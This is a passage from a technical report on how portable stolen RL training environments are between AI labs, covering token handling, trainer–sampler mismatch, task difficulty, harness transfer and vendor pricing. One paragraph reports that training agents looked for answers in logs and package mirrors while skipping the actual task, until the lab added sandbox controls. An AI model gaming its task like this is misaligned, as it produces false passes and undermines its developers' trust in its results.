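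Suppose the model generated "h" with a probability of 0.02 and then "aving" with a probability of 0.5, for a joint probability of 0.01. The pair "hav" and "ing" might have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.6, for a joint probability of 0.0006. If the attempt passes its tests, the trainer makes "hav" and "ing" more likely, even though the model generated "h" and "aving".

He and colleagues found two more causes. The first is the template that adds markers showing who wrote each message before a conversation reaches the model. It can treat old messages differently from new ones. Qwen's template, for example, can remove the marker that opened the model's reasoning in an earlier turn. The second is that servers tidy up tool calls, such as by correcting brackets or spacing, so the text may change before the harness sees it.

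Re-tokenizing rollouts probably has little effect on training in simple tasks. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four models on arithmetic and school mathematics. Up to 5.2% of rollouts changed, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. They also split tokens on purpose to test how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 moved a single update roughly half as far as switching to a different batch of rollouts. In full training runs, they split one token in ten, more than 100 times the highest natural rate. The version trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average difference in accuracy was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

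Agents that use tools over many turns are more exposed because their harnesses repeatedly resend the conversation. In *AT²PO* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on multi-step search questions and traced unstable training mainly to re-encoded text. Keeping the original tokens removed that source of instability. Dong and Qin didn't test templates or repaired tool calls, so their low rates don't contradict this result.

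The usual remedy is to keep the tokens and never rebuild them. In the training system described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), the server stores the tokens from each turn and determines how the next request is tokenized, while the harness keeps sending ordinary messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses the same method, with environments from OpenReward, the platform behind one of the public interface standards. OpenReward does not need access to the model's tokens. A rival could connect stolen environments to its own token handling in the same way.

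Some frameworks let the sampler read "hav" and "ing" in the next request and restore "h" and "aving" only when they assemble the training data. This is less reliable because the trainer then scores the model's next message as if the model had read different tokens from the ones it read. He and colleagues avoid this by joining two turns only if the tokens match exactly and otherwise starting a new training sample.

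This splits many rollouts. In their coding runs, only 36% stayed whole and the average rollout became 2.4 samples, partly because harnesses also summarise old messages or start helper agents. The trainer then needs a rule for averaging rewards. If a successful rollout with reward 1 becomes three samples and a failed one with reward 0 stays whole, the mean reward is 0.5 when averaged over rollouts and 0.75 when averaged over samples. In the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the success and failure get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 with the first rule, and +0.25 and −0.75 with the second. Of the four public frameworks that He and colleagues compared, two average over rollouts and two over samples.

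### When trainer and sampler disagree

Even when the trainer and the sampler process identical tokens, they can assign them different probabilities. They are separate programs written for different jobs, and they round numbers differently. The sampler may also be using older weights, since large systems keep generating text while the trainer updates the model.

Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". A tiny numerical difference can change which expert is chosen, and with it the probability, by a good deal. Cursor's model has this design, and its sampler runs on another company's servers. The sampler therefore records which experts it used for every token, and the trainer normally uses the same ones. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same remedy in a training framework from NVIDIA.

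Cursor also found that training broke down after about a hundred steps when it used a faster, approximate form of division to compress numbers to four bits. Switching to exact division fixed the problem. Someone who saw only the falling scores could easily have suspected that the tasks were at fault.

Importance weights correct for the remaining differences. The sampler records the probability $p_s$ it gave to each token, the trainer computes its own probability $p_t$, and the trainer multiplies the token's share of the update by

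$$w = \frac{p_t}{p_s}$$

Suppose a model must choose between two commands, A and B. The sampler gives each a probability of 0.5, but the trainer's version of the model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The weights are therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for A and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for B. In 100 attempts, the sampler produces about 50 of each command. After weighting, these count as 50 × 0.8 = 40 of A and 50 × 1.2 = 60 of B, which matches the trainer's probabilities. If A occurred in one of the two successful DeepChem attempts, its advantage of +1.73 would count as +1.38.

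This works poorly for rare tokens. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the weight is 10 and the token counts as +17.3. MiniMax therefore caps the weights. With a cap of 2, for example, the token would count as +3.46. The cap makes the correction less exact but keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the update.

Multiplying the weights for a whole rollout would be even worse. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% lower for each of 10,000 tokens, the combined weight would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00005, and the rollout would contribute almost nothing to training. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but the combined weight of a long rollout can still be far from 1. MiniMax and NVIDIA weight each token separately, and NVIDIA's framework also discards sequences on which the two probabilities differ too much.

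Importance weights can't correct for re-encoded text. They require the probability that the sampler recorded for each token, and re-encoding can produce tokens that the model never wrote, which have no recorded probability. A training system therefore needs both remedies.

All these faults arise between the rival's own sampler and trainer, so a lab that already trains agents has to deal with them even with environments it built itself. The faults could still make a stolen suite look worse than it is, particularly if its tasks run much longer than the rival's own.

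### Token problems that come with the environment

A few kinds of environment do come with such problems. The most common is one with its own harness, which may shorten the conversation, drop old screenshots or start helper agents. Hu and colleagues handle these changes with a recording proxy like the one in TRL. When a request no longer begins with the recorded conversation, the proxy starts a new training sample. *Polar* (2026) takes a similar approach with unmodified harnesses.

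This method fails if part of the harness isn't in the stolen files. MiniMax supports some agents whose rules for shortening the conversation are part of the training framework, so that the trainer can reproduce exactly what the model saw. A thief who took only the environment would have to recreate those rules. A copy without them might run well on short tasks but fail when a conversation exceeded the model's context limit.

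In another design, used by Nous Research's Atropos framework, the environment itself requests text from the model and sends finished, scored batches to the trainer. These environments may contain code written for the victim's vocabulary or chat template. Prompts or old rollouts that the victim stored as token numbers would also be meaningless to a model with a different vocabulary. Both faults are easy to notice, because the decoded text would be gibberish, and easy to fix if the files include the text or name the vocabulary.

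Rewards for speed are harder to carry over. MiniMax gives a bonus that depends on the ratio of an attempt's duration to a reference time. If the reference is ten minutes and an attempt takes eight, the ratio is 0.8. On a training stack half as fast, the same attempt takes 16 minutes and the ratio is 1.6. Faster attempts still earn more than slower ones because every attempt slows down, but the bonus may now be too large or too small relative to the reward for a correct answer. The rival could measure new reference times with its own model, which would take computing time but little engineering.

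### Services outside the sandbox

A copied environment may also call services that run elsewhere in the company that built it. DeepSeek treats even its package mirrors, which are local copies of public software collections, as critical. If a mirror goes down, agents fail tasks they could have solved, and the model is trained on incorrect scores of zero. A service missing from a rival's copy would have the same effect.

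The reports mention these services and resources:

| Service or resource | Example | Can a rival replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | DeepSeek's sandboxes install Python packages | Yes, with a public collection, unless it no longer has the right version |
| Web search and page reader | Alibaba and Salesforce use two commercial services, Serper and Jina | Yes, with a new account, but results change over time |
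| Judge model | Salesforce's research tasks compare answers with a reference | Yes, but some scores will differ |
| Simulated user | A second program at Alibaba supplies missing details and confirms payments | Yes, if the files contain its instructions and the facts it should know |
| App servers and databases | Alibaba hosts the servers behind its simulated phone apps | Yes, if the thief copied them too |
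| Private search index | Cursor's model searches code by meaning | Partly, because a new index will rank results differently |
| Company's own product servers | Cursor runs a copy of its product's back end for training | Only with a lot of work, unless the thief also has that code |
| Passwords, access keys and accounts | Apps on Alibaba's phones need accounts | The rival needs its own, since the victim can cancel stolen ones |
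| Physical devices | Alibaba trains on real phones | Yes, but the rival must buy phones and set up every app |

Most of these replacements require only ordinary engineering. Serper and Jina, for example, serve any paying customer, and a simulated user is usually a language model with a page of instructions. The rival would have to find every call to the victim's servers, but many would cause connection errors in the first test runs.

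Checking such replacements is harder than making them. A reference solution for a bug-fix task already contains the correct code and doesn't use the search tool, so it will pass even if that tool is broken. If the tool returns an empty list instead of an error, the model may learn to stop using it. A rival would notice this only by reading the model's attempts or counting how often each tool returned something useful.

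Cursor is the clearest published case of training environments being tied to a company's own systems. The company wants its model to practise with exactly the tools that customers will use, so it maintains a separate copy of its product's back end, which its engineers use to prepare and run training tasks. Some tools, including semantic search, run outside the sandbox, and the system controls which tools each environment offers and how strict they are. A thief with only the containers would get the code and could give the model a shell and a file editor, but would lose part of what makes the tasks resemble work in Cursor.

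How much that loss matters depends on the rival's aim. A company that wanted a copy of Cursor's model for Cursor's own editor would need the back end. A lab that wanted a model that was better at programming could use its own harness and search tool, and the hidden tests would grade the resulting code just as well. The environments' dependence on Cursor's back end therefore makes it harder to copy the model's fit with the product than to reuse the tasks.

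Alibaba's real phones are a stronger barrier because the tasks depend on apps that change, log users out and show unexpected pop-ups. Alibaba built the system because simulated phones don't reproduce these conditions. A scheduler avoids faulty phones, and a judge model distinguishes the trained model's mistakes from device or network failures. A thief could copy the instructions and the scheduler's code, but would still have to assemble the phones, accounts and apps. The simulated phone environments, which run in containers with their own app servers, would be much easier to move.

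Some outside services stop agents from cheating. DeepSeek and Cursor both filter their sandboxes' internet traffic, and DeepSeek also blocks access to certain files and internal connections. DeepSeek added these controls after agents looked for answers in logs and package mirrors instead of solving the task. As with LEGO-RL's firewall, a copied environment without the controls would still run but could produce false passes. The tools for blocking access are standard parts of Linux, but the victim may store the list of what to block for each task with its training code.

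## Training experiments: the same environments with different models

An environment can run properly on a new training stack, score attempts correctly and still improve the model very little. For example, *LegoEnv* (2026) assembled environments automatically, checked that reference solutions earned the reward and that doing nothing didn't, and trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,516 of them. The model's reward on the training tasks kept climbing, but its test score rose only from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

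The team had picked most of these tasks because a teacher model solved them in one to six of eight attempts. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would have gained more from tasks picked for Qwen. But a rival with a stolen suite would also start with tasks chosen for another model.

### Difficulty depends on the model

Under GRPO, only a mixed group, with both successes and failures, produces an update. For a model that passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts form a mixed group is

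$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for very hard tasks, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts is useful is roughly $np$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Halving the pass rate therefore roughly halves the share of useful groups.

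Suppose the victim chose tasks that its model passes 30% of the time, and the rival's weaker model passes them 1% of the time. If each task is attempted in groups of eight, 94% of the victim's groups produce an update, compared with 8% of the rival's. The rival's other groups use compute without improving its model. A much stronger model that passes 99% of the time would also get updates from only 8% of its groups.

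*DRIFT* (2026) puts the comfortable range at pass rates between about 18% and 82%, where roughly 80% or more of groups of eight attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. The people Barber and Denain interviewed accept much harder tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

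Training runs tend to go badly when the model fails every attempt at many of the tasks. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such tasks and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that those tasks caused the poor results, because a weaker model would both fail more tasks and score lower.

Task difficulty also changes for the victim as its own model improves. NVIDIA collected newer tasks for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and measured the model's rewards on them before training. It did both again a few months later for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A rival's model is much like the victim's next model in this respect, and the rival can take the same measurements. Sixteen attempts at each of 100,000 tasks come to 1.6 million attempts, under 2% of what Reflection generated in four weeks. But the rival can't know in advance how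 many tasks will be left after it discards the unsuitable ones.

### What a rival with a weaker model can do

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts per task, but at a 1% pass rate the rival still needs about 100 attempts for each success, however it groups them. With 6,400 attempts, 100 tasks with 64 attempts each give about 47 mixed groups (those with both successes and failures), while 800 tasks with eight attempts each give about 62. Large groups do put more weight on a rare success. With the usual formula, a lone success gets an advantage of +7.94 in a group of 64 and +2.65 in a group of eight. Large groups make most sense when the rival has few suitable tasks.

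A thief with a weaker model can also start with easier tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solved them, and controlled how many it drew from each. As the model improves, problems that it never solved can become learnable. Starting with easier tasks works only if the stolen suite still has them. If the victim dropped every task its own model had mastered, it may have removed the ones a weaker model needs, unless it kept an archive of them that the thief also copied.

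Supervised training on successful rollouts needs only one successful attempt per task and no failed ones for comparison. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs trailing the leaders tend to prefer this method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. If the stolen files include successful rollouts from the victim's model, the rival can train on them without running the environments. Otherwise it can have a stronger open model solve the tasks.

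Supervised training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with prior supervised training improved immediately, while the base model needed about 40 steps before its reward began to rise. In another, the base model reached a match rate of 10.0% when only fully correct answers earned credit and 48.8% when partly correct answers also earned some. A rival could add partial credit to a stolen grader fairly easily if the grader runs several tests or checks a list of criteria.

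For tasks the model never solves, the rival can give it part of the answer. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts each attempt from the opening of a reference solution, and a longer opening usually raises the success rate. *Learning to Hint* adds hints instead. The DeepChem fix is only one line, so it is hard to give only part of it, but the prompt could name the function that reports the dataset's size. The rival would have to withdraw this help as the model improved, or the model might learn to solve only tasks that come with it.

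In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change a task's difficulty without editing its code or grader. They put a wrapper around the environment that can alter the starting point, the permitted actions or what the model sees. For example, if the model must put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated household, the wrapper can wash the mug in advance or hide it in a drawer. An AI system reads the model's attempts, writes such changes and tests them on new attempts. Training Qwen3-8B on the adjusted environments instead of the originals raised its success rate from 85.5% to 88.4% on household tasks and from 66.0% to 67.4% on a shopping simulation. The gains were small, but the method suits someone who doesn't fully understand an environment's code, because it mostly works through the ordinary `reset()` and `step()` functions.

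A model can pick up bad habits if the rival trains it on only part of the victim's collection. Every request in LegoEnv asks the model to change something, so the model never practises declining. After supervised training on these environments, two weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of recognising when no tool applies. The victim may have had other tasks, perhaps in a different suite, that corrected such a habit.

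### What the base model contributes

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gave two models of the same size identical training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps, Qwen-2.5-3B got about 60% of puzzles right and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. The paper links the difference to behaviors such as checking results and backtracking from dead ends.

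Later work suggests that the difference comes mainly from earlier training and that a lab can change it. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in one to 15 of 16 attempts, which excluded those it never solved. The gap between the two families remained. After training on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on the MATH-500 test and Llama-3.2-3B gained 10.8. Llama neared its maximum training reward after 55 steps, compared with 170 for Qwen, but had largely memorised the problems.

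Part of that contrast may come from the set-up. The Qwen model was a base model, which may gain quickly just by learning how to present its answers, while the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions. Eight problems is also an extreme case. Llama did much better with 512 or more problems, and a stolen suite would probably have thousands.

Rahman and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving a Llama base model more pretraining on mathematics, followed by supervised training on worked reasoning. The model then improved in all the settings where it had previously failed. Supervised training on the same prompts with only the final solutions didn't work.

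They also deliberately assigned wrong answers to some problems. This did little harm to Qwen's results in mathematics and science, but when at least half the answers were wrong, Qwen did worse on graph puzzles and Llama did worse on mathematics. Wrong rewards in a faulty port might likewise do the most harm in subjects where the rival's model is weak, although the error rates in the porting exercises described earlier were all far below half.

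*Endless Terminals* (2026) and *SETA* (2026) each trained more than one model on a single set of command-line environments. *T1* (2026) trained one large model on two sets, including the public collection from *Tmax* (2026). *Endless Terminals* and *SETA* report scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while *T1* uses version 2.1.

| Environments | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | 2.2 |
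| Endless Terminals | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Endless Terminals | Qwen-3-8B, after supervised training | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| SETA | Qwen3-8B (best runs) | 3.6 | 12 |
| SETA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 43 |
| Tmax | Qwen3.5-122B | 43.8 | 47.2 |
| RST-38k | Qwen3.5-122B | 43.8 | 59.9 |

All the models improved, but by very different amounts. On a benchmark of only 89 tasks, the three Endless Terminals models went from solving zero tasks to two, two to three, and one to six. The model with supervised training gained the most despite a low starting score, though a difference of a few tasks is weak evidence. SETA's environments helped the weak Qwen model more than the strong DeepSeek model, whose three-point gain is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

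Training on Tmax's tasks raised the 122-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, while training on RST-38k's raised it by 16.1. The Tmax team had worked with models of up to 27 billion parameters, so many of its tasks may have been too easy for the larger model. The two sets may also differ in quality or variety.

Some environments transfer without much trouble. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) developed its environments and rewards on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, then used them on two models with 32 billion, one from a different family, and most of the gains remained. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on factual questions produced lasting improvements in OLMo, Llama and Qwen models.

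*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math improved even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Other model families benefited less consistently. A higher score after training therefore doesn't by itself show that a port's grader works. A rival could check the grader by training a second copy of the model with shuffled rewards and comparing the scores.

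Most of these comparisons use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A lab that could use a large stolen suite would probably have a much larger model with broad pretraining and plenty of supervised training in tool use. So the difference between Qwen and Llama on Countdown is likely larger than the difference between two such labs' models would be.

### Outsiders who trained on other people's environments

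*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest before-and-after figures for a commercial environment. Surge AI, which sells data and environments to AI labs, built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The model plays a customer support agent, and a judge model grades its final answer against expert-written criteria. Surge used the shop to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released publicly. Training made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. Surge doesn't say how many chips it used.

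| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 Corecraft tasks held back from training | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| Toolathlon: long jobs across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| τ²-Bench Retail: customer service | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| BFCL Parallel: several tool calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL Simple: single tool calls | 91.5 | 93.5 |

The gain on Toolathlon is the most interesting because its jobs include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The trained model solved 19 of the 108 jobs in all three runs, up from 10. Surge designed the environment to expose weaknesses in leading models, and nothing suggests that it fitted the tasks to GLM. The reward was the share of criteria that an answer met, so the model could learn from a group of attempts even if none met them all.

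Surge has a commercial interest in this result. Its engineers also ran the training, so although the model was unfamiliar, the experiment doesn't test whether a team new to the environments could train with them. Mehta and colleagues say they have not yet tried other base models.

INTELLECT-3 is closer to an outsider's position. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, another Z.ai model, with 106 billion parameters, and gathered much of its training material from other groups:

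| Subject | Problems | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Four public collections |
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience |
| Logic puzzles | 11,600 | SynLogic, including its graders |
| Programming | 8,600 | Prime Intellect's own SYNTHETIC-2 |
| Web research | 2,200 | Z.ai's DeepDive |

There were also bug-fix tasks in three public formats. The whole project, including supervised training and side experiments, used 512 NVIDIA H200 chips over two months.

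The finished model beat Z.ai's own trained version of the same base model on all six tests reported. It scored 90.8% against 84.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the lead was only 74.4% to 73.3%. Much of this lead may come from the earlier supervised training on more than 200 billion tokens of examples. The report shows scores rising during reinforcement learning but doesn't isolate how much the environments contributed.

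The team had to adapt some of what they borrowed. The rule-based grader for mathematics rejected a noticeable number of correct answers, so they added a small judge model to recheck every failure. In one bug-fix harness, they replaced the command that ends an attempt because the model wrote at length in an unused field. They rewrote part of another harness to suit the way the model calls tools. These repairs were ordinary, and the team could identify the need for them from the model's behavior without asking the original authors.

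Difficulty ratings from a different model were good enough for initial filtering. Senghaas and colleagues used small Qwen models of 4 billion parameters to rate the mathematics, programming, science and logic problems, then removed the easy ones. During training, they relied on the large model's own results. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their version of the web research environment for 122 steps to check that its reward rose. A rival could run the same small test on a stolen environment before training a large model on it.

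The report also gives enough data for a rough estimate of how much more compute poorly matched tasks need. Reinforcement learning used 480 chips and took about 1,500 seconds for each step of 4,096 attempts, or about three chip-minutes per attempt. Each success therefore takes about ten chip-minutes at a 30% pass rate and nearly five chip-hours at 1%.

Another team retrained models on the public Tmax environments, replacing the original sandbox service with containers on its own machines. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that the team kept only about 30% of the environments after filtering for quality. The team's gains from reinforcement learning were, on average, about twice the Tmax team's on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Both teams used the same base models, harness and training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't test a different model,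 but it does show that outsiders can move environments to new sandboxes and get larger gains than the original team.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models are weaker evidence of portability, because NVIDIA assembled the collection for its own training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that scores on many benchmarks rose steadily as one model trained on several kinds of environment at once. The next model in the series used 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million rollouts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that NVIDIA put bug-fix tasks in a separate stage because their slow rollouts would have delayed the rest of the training. Choices like this one, and the proportions of different tasks, are part of the training recipe, so a thief who took only the environments would have to work them out by experiment.

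Nearly all these outsiders had help that a thief might lack. Prime Intellect offers more than 2,500 environments under open licences and advertises that they connect to NVIDIA's software. Surge packages Corecraft with its prompts, tools and data in one container that should work with any suitable training framework. A lab's private suite may have no instructions, and only the people who wrote it may know its quirks. Published experiments also tend to be the ones that worked, because a team that gained nothing from borrowed environments would have little reason to write a paper.

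### Training in one harness and working in another

A rival might train its model in the stolen harness and then use it in a product with a different one. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, tested how much of the improvement remains after such a change. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first on a stronger model's successful rollouts and then with reinforcement learning on up to 343 tasks. The reinforcement learning was small in scale and needed only eight chips. They trained one version in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness, and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw (a more elaborate relative of ZeroClaw) and OpenAI's Codex.

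| Harnesses used in training | Score in ZeroClaw (%) | Score in OpenClaw (%) | Score in Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The version trained only in ZeroClaw improved in all three harnesses, but by much less in the two it wasn't trained in. It gained about a third as much as the version trained in all three did in OpenClaw, and less than a quarter as much in Codex.

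The 9-billion-parameter Tmax model also beat its base model in three harnesses that it hadn't trained in. In *Harness-S* (2026), a small Qwen model kept its lead over models trained in other ways when the researchers moved it to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in its training harness.

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded bug-fix attempts from four harnesses and found no significant improvement in an unseen harness. But the model improved by only 0.48 or 0.77 points in the four training harnesses, depending on how they calculated the advantages, so there was little gain to carry over. The choice of harness affected scores far more than training did, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

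The experiment's two ways of calculating advantages matter to a rival that trains with the stolen harness and its own side by side. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in one harness and all four fail in the other. If the trainer compares attempts only within each harness, it makes no update. If it pools all eight, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, so the model may learn habits specific to the better harness. Pooling produced more updates in the experiment but did not consistently improve results in the unseen harness.

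Labs deliberately vary the harness during training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a model trained in a single harness often learns that harness's conventions along with the task. NVIDIA mixed harnesses for Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same reason. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes building many small harnesses from interchangeable pieces, because the parts of commercial harnesses are hard to change separately.

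A stolen harness may also fit the victim's model too closely to be worth keeping. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that rewrites the harness's tools during training whenever a change helps the current model. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting model and harness together scored 9.8 points higher than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Updating the tools as the model changed worked better than freezing an early version. Someone who stole such a harness would have a frozen version fitted to another lab's model.

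The rival can avoid most of this by putting its own harness around the stolen tasks from the start. With Yu and colleagues' framework, a new harness requires changes only to the sandbox. Switching harnesses is simple for bug-fixing tasks but harder for tasks with their own tools, such as one that searches a company's customer records. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept custom tools, so Yu and colleagues had to explain each tool in an instruction file. Even the model trained in all three harnesses scored lower in those two than in ZeroClaw.

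## Interviews and market reports on environments sold to several labs

A company that sells one environment to three labs has to get it working in three training stacks, often with little knowledge of what happens inside them. A thief faces a similar problem in moving a stolen environment to a new stack, so each repeat sale is a small test of portability.

Some vendors sell the same product to more than one customer. Mercor, one of the largest, pays lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made collections that it sells to several customers. Newer labs tend to choose these because it makes little sense for ten labs to build the same thing separately. AI Engineer's *Surge AI* names Google,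 Anthropic and OpenAI as customers for Surge's datasets, some of which are ready-made, but doesn't show that any two of them bought the same one.

Small vendors may be less likely to sell the same environment to several labs. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, and most keep their code private and sell under exclusive contracts.

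### What vendors deliver and what it costs

Barber and Denain report that vendors often, but not always, deliver an environment as a Docker container. Prime Intellect's hub uses lighter Python packages. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model doesn't use tools.

A container holds the software but doesn't determine how the model operates it. HUD, which makes tools for building environments, puts both the software, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, and an MCP server in each container, according to Kourabi and Patel. The server lists the tools the model can call. When the model calls `click(x,y)`, the server performs the click and returns the result. Any harness that supports MCP should be able to use such a container. Mercor's copies of Salesforce and Microsoft 365 accept MCP calls, typed commands or direct control of the screen, so Mercor needs to know even less about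 the customer's harness.

| Item | Typical price | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several of their interviewees |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Foody |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
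| Exclusive instead of non-exclusive deal | 4 to 5 times as much | Two founders they interviewed |

Mechanize, a vendor of software engineering environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a rival that stole 10,000 tasks would avoid paying $2 million to $20 million for them but would still need about $24 million of compute. Mechanize has a commercial reason to stress the cost of compute, since a high compute cost makes expensive, high-quality tasks look like better value.

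A sale also doesn't prove that the customer used the environment for reinforcement learning. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one, but vendors often can't see what customers do with their products. Trailing labs are more interested in supervised training, and a lab can collect successful attempts for that without connecting the environment to a reinforcement learning system. Sales to those labs are decent evidence that environments run and score properly elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they work in full-scale reinforcement learning.

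The websites OpenAI bought are better evidence that environments last. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent, that each is a one-time purchase, and that labs reuse such environments for later models. An environment that stays useful through several generations of models probably also survives some changes to the training stack, but in this case the lab that owns the environment also makes those changes and can fix what breaks.

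### Buyers' format requirements

A thief who copied environments from ten vendors might face ten formats, unless the victim had required its vendors to use one. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies and requires them to follow specific sandbox frameworks in most domains, because managing so many vendors is otherwise a lot of work. No public document from Anthropic confirms this.

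If they are right, a suite stolen from Anthropic would need a few adapters, perhaps one per framework, rather than one per vendor. The frameworks also couldn't be very secret, because more than a dozen small companies would know them well enough to build for them. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic advises some new vendors on building environments.

According to Kourabi and Patel, Google DeepMind's researchers buy environments separately for different teams and projects. Environments stolen from the company might therefore come in several formats. This is only a guess based on how it buys them, since a central engineering team could convert them all to one format afterwards.

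Like the size of Reflection's collection, the volume of purchases is a reason to expect uniform formats. Foody says some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, or more than 1,600 a day.

### What the exclusivity premium suggests

An exclusive deal costs a lab four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one, most likely because the lab expects its rivals to benefit from the same environment. If environments worked in only one training stack, labs would have no need to pay to keep them from rivals.

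But the vendor also has to be paid for the sales it gives up. Let $P$ be the non-exclusive price, $n$ the number of labs that would buy at that price, and $c$ the vendor's cost of getting the environment working for each lab after the first. The exclusive price $E$ at which the vendor earns the same either way is

$$E = nP - (n-1)c$$

With $E = 4.5P$, the middle of the founders' range, this gives

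$$c = \frac{n - 4.5}{n - 1}\,P$$

For a $1,000 task, the premium would imply that each extra delivery costs $125 if there were five potential buyers, $300 if there were six, and about $610 if there were ten. The premium therefore can't show how much it costs to move an environment unless one also knows how many labs would have bought it.

With only three potential buyers, the vendor would give up at most $2,000 in further sales, so an exclusive price of $3,000 would be enough even if delivery cost nothing. The founders' ratio implies an exclusive price of $4,500. Kourabi and Patel's figure of one to three customers per vendor doesn't show that vendors usually have so few potential buyers, because exclusive contracts also limit the number of customers. Many more labs might have been willing to buy.

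The two kinds of deal may also involve different products. Foody says separate teams at Mercor do custom work exclusively for one important customer, while its ready-made collections go to many. Part of the premium could therefore pay for tasks written to order.

Secrecy is another possible explanation. A lab's orders reveal what it wants its next model to do, which is worth hiding from competitors even if they couldn't run the environments. Barber and Denain list confidentiality among labs' reasons for building environments themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped using Scale AI, formerly one of the largest data suppliers, when Meta absorbed most of it, so that Meta wouldn't see the data they wanted most.

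The premium for exclusivity is still some evidence that labs consider environments useful to their rivals, but it is based on what two founders said. An exclusive contract also keeps out rivals who would pay for the environment and get the vendor's help. A lab could reasonably worry much less about a thief, who would not get that help.

### Sales to Chinese labs

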